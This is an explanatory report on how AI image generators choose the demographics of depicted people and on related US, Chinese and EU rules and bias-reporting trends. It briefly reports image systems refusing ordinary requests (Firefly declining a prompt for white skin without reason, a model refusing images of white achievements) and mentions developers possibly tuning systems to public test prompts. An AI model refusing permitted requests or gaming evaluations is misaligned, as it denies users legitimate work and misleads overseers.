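Adobe presents better representation as a way to win customers. Women own about 13 million (20.5%) of India's 63 million small and medium-sized businesses, but Adobe found that its stock library returned generic and repetitive pictures for "Indian women at work". Adobe Design describes fixing this as a matter of reach and value, not of "aligning with a particular ideology". Companies have an interest in describing their work this way, so Adobe may have other reasons that it doesn't state publicly.

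The intended customer also affects which errors a company will tolerate. Adobe told Albergotti that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". Google couldn't easily make that defence for a general chatbot. Raghavan called Gemini a tool for creativity and productivity, but wrote that people in historical contexts should look accurate.

### Competing views of a good default

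OpenAI and Google both chose diversity by default. In its DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show a wider range of people when a prompt doesn't specify the makeup of a group. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan gave football players and someone walking a dog as examples of prompts that leave people's identities open. The best argument for this default is that any picture of a person must give them a particular appearance, so if the model's unadjusted output is skewed, a developer that does nothing also favors some groups over others.

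This default is hard to apply consistently. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people". The rewritten prompt included the words "diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", a typical rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the images showed very little. OpenAI had described its policy in terms of groups, which may be why the words "a group of" made a difference that few users would expect.

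Another view is that a system should follow the user's words literally. The customers who wanted to switch off DALL·E 3's rewriter were asking for this, and it suits users who have an exact image in mind. OpenAI accepts this view for traits that the user specifies, even when the result is historically false. No developer defends it in the documents cited so far as a policy for prompts that leave those traits unspecified, so it is conjecture that Midjourney or any other developer intervenes less for this reason.

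Following a prompt literally can't determine who appears in an image if the prompt doesn't specify it. Baum and Villasenor made 20 images of "a successful person", and every one seemed to show a young white man in Western business clothes. The rewritten prompts described offices and tailored suits but didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model filled those in.

Adobe adapts the default to the user's location. Adobe Design's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes assigning values to how race or skin tone is distributed across regions, so that a prompt such as "woman" returns people who represent the user's region. Li's slides also mention different debiasing strategies for different regions. This makes users more likely to see people who look like those around them, and the developer doesn't need one demographic mix for the whole world.

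Regional proportions can make minorities nearly invisible. Suppose a group makes up 3% of a region's population and the system returns four pictures per request, each showing one person. The chance that at least one picture shows someone from the group is

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%.

If the system instead gave six groups equal shares, the chance would be

1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%.

The user's location may also be the wrong location to consider. Baum and Villasenor point out that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik needs a different mix of people from one in Tokyo. A system that considered only the user's location would put the same mix in both. Designers working for clients abroad would have the same problem even when their prompts don't name a place.

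Adapting to location doesn't always seem to satisfy local users. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, a thread on Adobe's support forum, itsf999 (2025) complained that Firefly's pictures of several people showed mostly people of color, although the user lived in Europe and had almost entirely white clients. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly uses a person's location to show ethnicities similar to those of the region, and that a VPN, which can disguise a location, would change the result. The user denied connecting through another country and said that Firefly had refused, without giving a reason, a prompt specifying white skin. Without the pictures or the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the location adjustment failed or how large the mismatch was.

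Personal settings remove the need for a system to guess from a user's location, but they only help people who know about them and change them. Nizam and Davis go further by letting the user declare a target mix, but someone still has to choose a fallback for users who declare nothing. Their fallback is equal shares of skin types, which is a form of diversity by default.

### The US order on "woke AI"

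On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It rejects "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an ideology, and its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

Two of the order's three examples involve images. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings, and another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. The order doesn't name the companies, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects it to the 2024 controversies over Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

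The order covers only federal purchases and defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so it doesn't regulate image generators directly. But in ChatGPT and Gemini, a language model processes the user's request before it reaches the image generator. If an agency buys such a product, standing instructions to diversify the people in images could plausibly fall under the order.

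The neutrality rule makes an exception for judgments that the user requests or can readily see, and vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A prompt rewriter with public instructions would therefore be easier to defend than one with hidden instructions. It is less clear how the order applies to open prompts, because its definition of DEI doesn't distinguish between a picture of a Black founding father, which is historically false, and a picture of a Black doctor, which isn't.

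The White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) as guidance to agencies on 11 December 2025. Agencies buying a language model must ask the vendor for a usage policy, documentation such as a model or system card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the rules. They may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests. The guidance avoids requiring vendors to hand over model weights.

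Agencies must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request for image generators. They don't have to apply it to language models they obtain under a free open-source licence, although they should still check those models before use. The documents an agency requests for the same product could therefore depend on whether it buys access or downloads the weights for free.

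Government Executive (2025) reports that the budget office held listening sessions with industry before issuing the guidance. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) had turned the guidance into instructions for its own purchases.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts for much of the federal government, proposed stricter terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its drafts of March and June 2026. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was unbiased, while the June draft required them to ensure it. The June draft no longer mentions DEI by name, but it lists training-data selection,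 fine-tuning and system prompts among the ways a developer might introduce ideological content.

Under the same draft, the agency could test a system without warning and keep its benchmarks secret until it took action against the contractor. A contractor therefore couldn't know in advance whether an even mix of men and women among doctors would pass. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) on 3 August, the last day for comments.

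### Chinese and European rules, and how companies responded

China regulates discrimination by AI systems more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to image generation services offered to the public. Providers must take effective steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation or health, including when they choose training data. The rules don't specify, for example, who should appear in a picture of a doctor.

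The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't specify this either. Developers of general-purpose models must document, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases in their training data. They must give regulators this documentation on request but don't have to publish it, so a regulator could learn about a data filter that the public doesn't know about. Most open-source models are exempt from these requirements.

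Under Vought's guidance, American agencies may ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations. Pullin and colleagues report that the GSA's draft would require contractors to disclose such changes within 30 days of winning a contract. A developer that adjusted its training data to meet China's rule might have to explain the adjustment to an American agency that objects to manipulating representation.

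In the documents cited so far, no developer attributes a change in image defaults to any of these laws. The clearest responses followed public criticism. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February 2024 and restored the feature in late August. In March 2024 Adobe conceded that the historical images Albergotti had generated were "inadvertently off base" and said it could fix such problems by retraining or adjusting filters. The Adobe employee's reply about matching ethnicity to location came on 1 August 2025, nine days after Trump signed the order, so Adobe had apparently not dropped that approach.

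### Why demographic results disappeared

OpenAI published demographic results for GPT-4o in March 2025 but included none in its cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, and gave no reason in either card. Other risks may have taken priority. OpenAI warns in both cards about more convincing deepfakes. For version 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to assess generated images such as infographics, and built a set of 772 images to test how well its monitor detected dangerous biological content. For version 2.5, it had the model answer biology and cybersecurity questions inside generated images, then graded the answers.

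Interviews by Reuel and colleagues support this explanation across the industry. In September 2025 they spoke to ten people involved in developing or evaluating models, or in running the organisations that make them. Interviewees said sensitive content, such as hate speech, was a high priority because it threatens a company's reputation, whereas bias seemed less closely tied to that risk. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

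Computing cost is an unlikely reason to stop demographic testing. A test with 100 prompts and 20 images per prompt would take 2,000 images, fewer than OpenAI generated to test version 2.0's standard mode for policy violations. Staff time could still be a constraint.

OpenAI may also have dropped the measure because it considered the problem solved. The historical accuracy score, which was already close to its maximum, fits this explanation, but the demographic results don't. OpenAI wrote in the same 2025 addendum that challenges remained "particularly around demographic representation". It would have needed to make a great deal of progress since then to justify dropping the measure, and it hasn't published any evidence of that.

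Disclosure may also have become riskier. One for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". This is direct evidence of political pressure on one developer, but the interviews were anonymous and covered many kinds of model, so they can't explain OpenAI's choice.

The American order can't have started the wider decline in bias reporting. The figures below are averages of Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models, on their scale of 0 to 3.

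| Release date | Models | Average detail of bias reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.57 |

Most of the fall came before Trump signed the order in July 2025. The average for that quarter was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, though it covers only 11 models. Changes in which developers released models could explain part of the trend, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic.

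Bias results may instead be appearing outside developers' public reports. Agencies can now request bias evaluations privately, so a company could give an agency its figures without publishing them. Outside researchers also do much of the public testing. Reuel and colleagues gave third-party evaluations an average score of 2.64 for detail across their seven topics, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. But outsiders can't report what a developer's private tests found or which mitigations were active.

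Internal records could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Other risks took priority | OpenAI stopped running the test and moved the staff to other evaluations |
| OpenAI thought the problem was solved | Later results met a target that OpenAI had set, and testing then stopped |
| Disclosure became costly | Testing continued, and someone removed the results from a draft card |
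| Results moved elsewhere | The same tests appear in procurement files, customer documents or research papers |

The later cards also omit the rate at which the system wrongly refuses ordinary requests, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o. That rate has no obvious connection with DEI, so its absence is weak evidence that OpenAI narrowed the cards in general. Political pressure could still have influenced the decision about demographic results, and OpenAI could have left out the refusal rate because a high one would be embarrassing.

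### The case for and against a common reporting standard

Reuel and colleagues recommend standard templates for reporting social effects, better access for independent evaluators, and safe harbors, which would protect developers that report problems in good faith. A shared reporting requirement would also make criticism fairer, because a company can now avoid it by publishing nothing, even if its results are worse than those a competitor publishes.

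A useful template for image systems could be short, listing the prompts, the number of images per prompt, the results for each prompt, the number of missing images, and whether a rewriter was active. With that information, readers could have worked out why OpenAI described DALL·E 3's people as mostly female in 2023 and mostly male in 2025. Based on Nizam and Davis' method, the template could also include the mix the developer was aiming for. Adobe could declare regional proportions and OpenAI a broader mix, and readers could check how close each came.

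Reuel and colleagues also describe how reporting could go wrong. Developers might satisfy the template without improving anything. Averages could hide poor results for people who belong to several groups, such as older Black women. Small developers and those in poorer countries would find the work harder to afford. One interviewee wanted technical experts from outside the companies to help regulators, to keep the companies from shaping the rules to suit themselves.

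If the prompts used to test an image model are public, a developer can tune its system to those prompts without changing how it responds to others. A hosted system can also change soon after the test. An independent tester could reduce both problems by keeping some prompts secret and repeating the test at intervals. The political risk is harder to remove, because a published table showing the share of each race and gender in the images could become evidence in a dispute over a federal contract. A safe harbor would protect an American contractor only if the government agreed not to use the results as evidence in such disputes.

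Most of these objections are stronger against a rule about which mix to show than against a rule about how to report it. Developers can disagree about whether a picture of a doctor should reflect the world, the user's country or the user's own settings, and still count the doctors in the same way. Counting alone would not be enough, because it would have missed the dark, lonely rooms in DALL·E 3's pictures of people with mental disorders. A reporting template that covered such details would need ratings from members of the groups depicted, which cost more than running a classifier and are harder to compare between countries.
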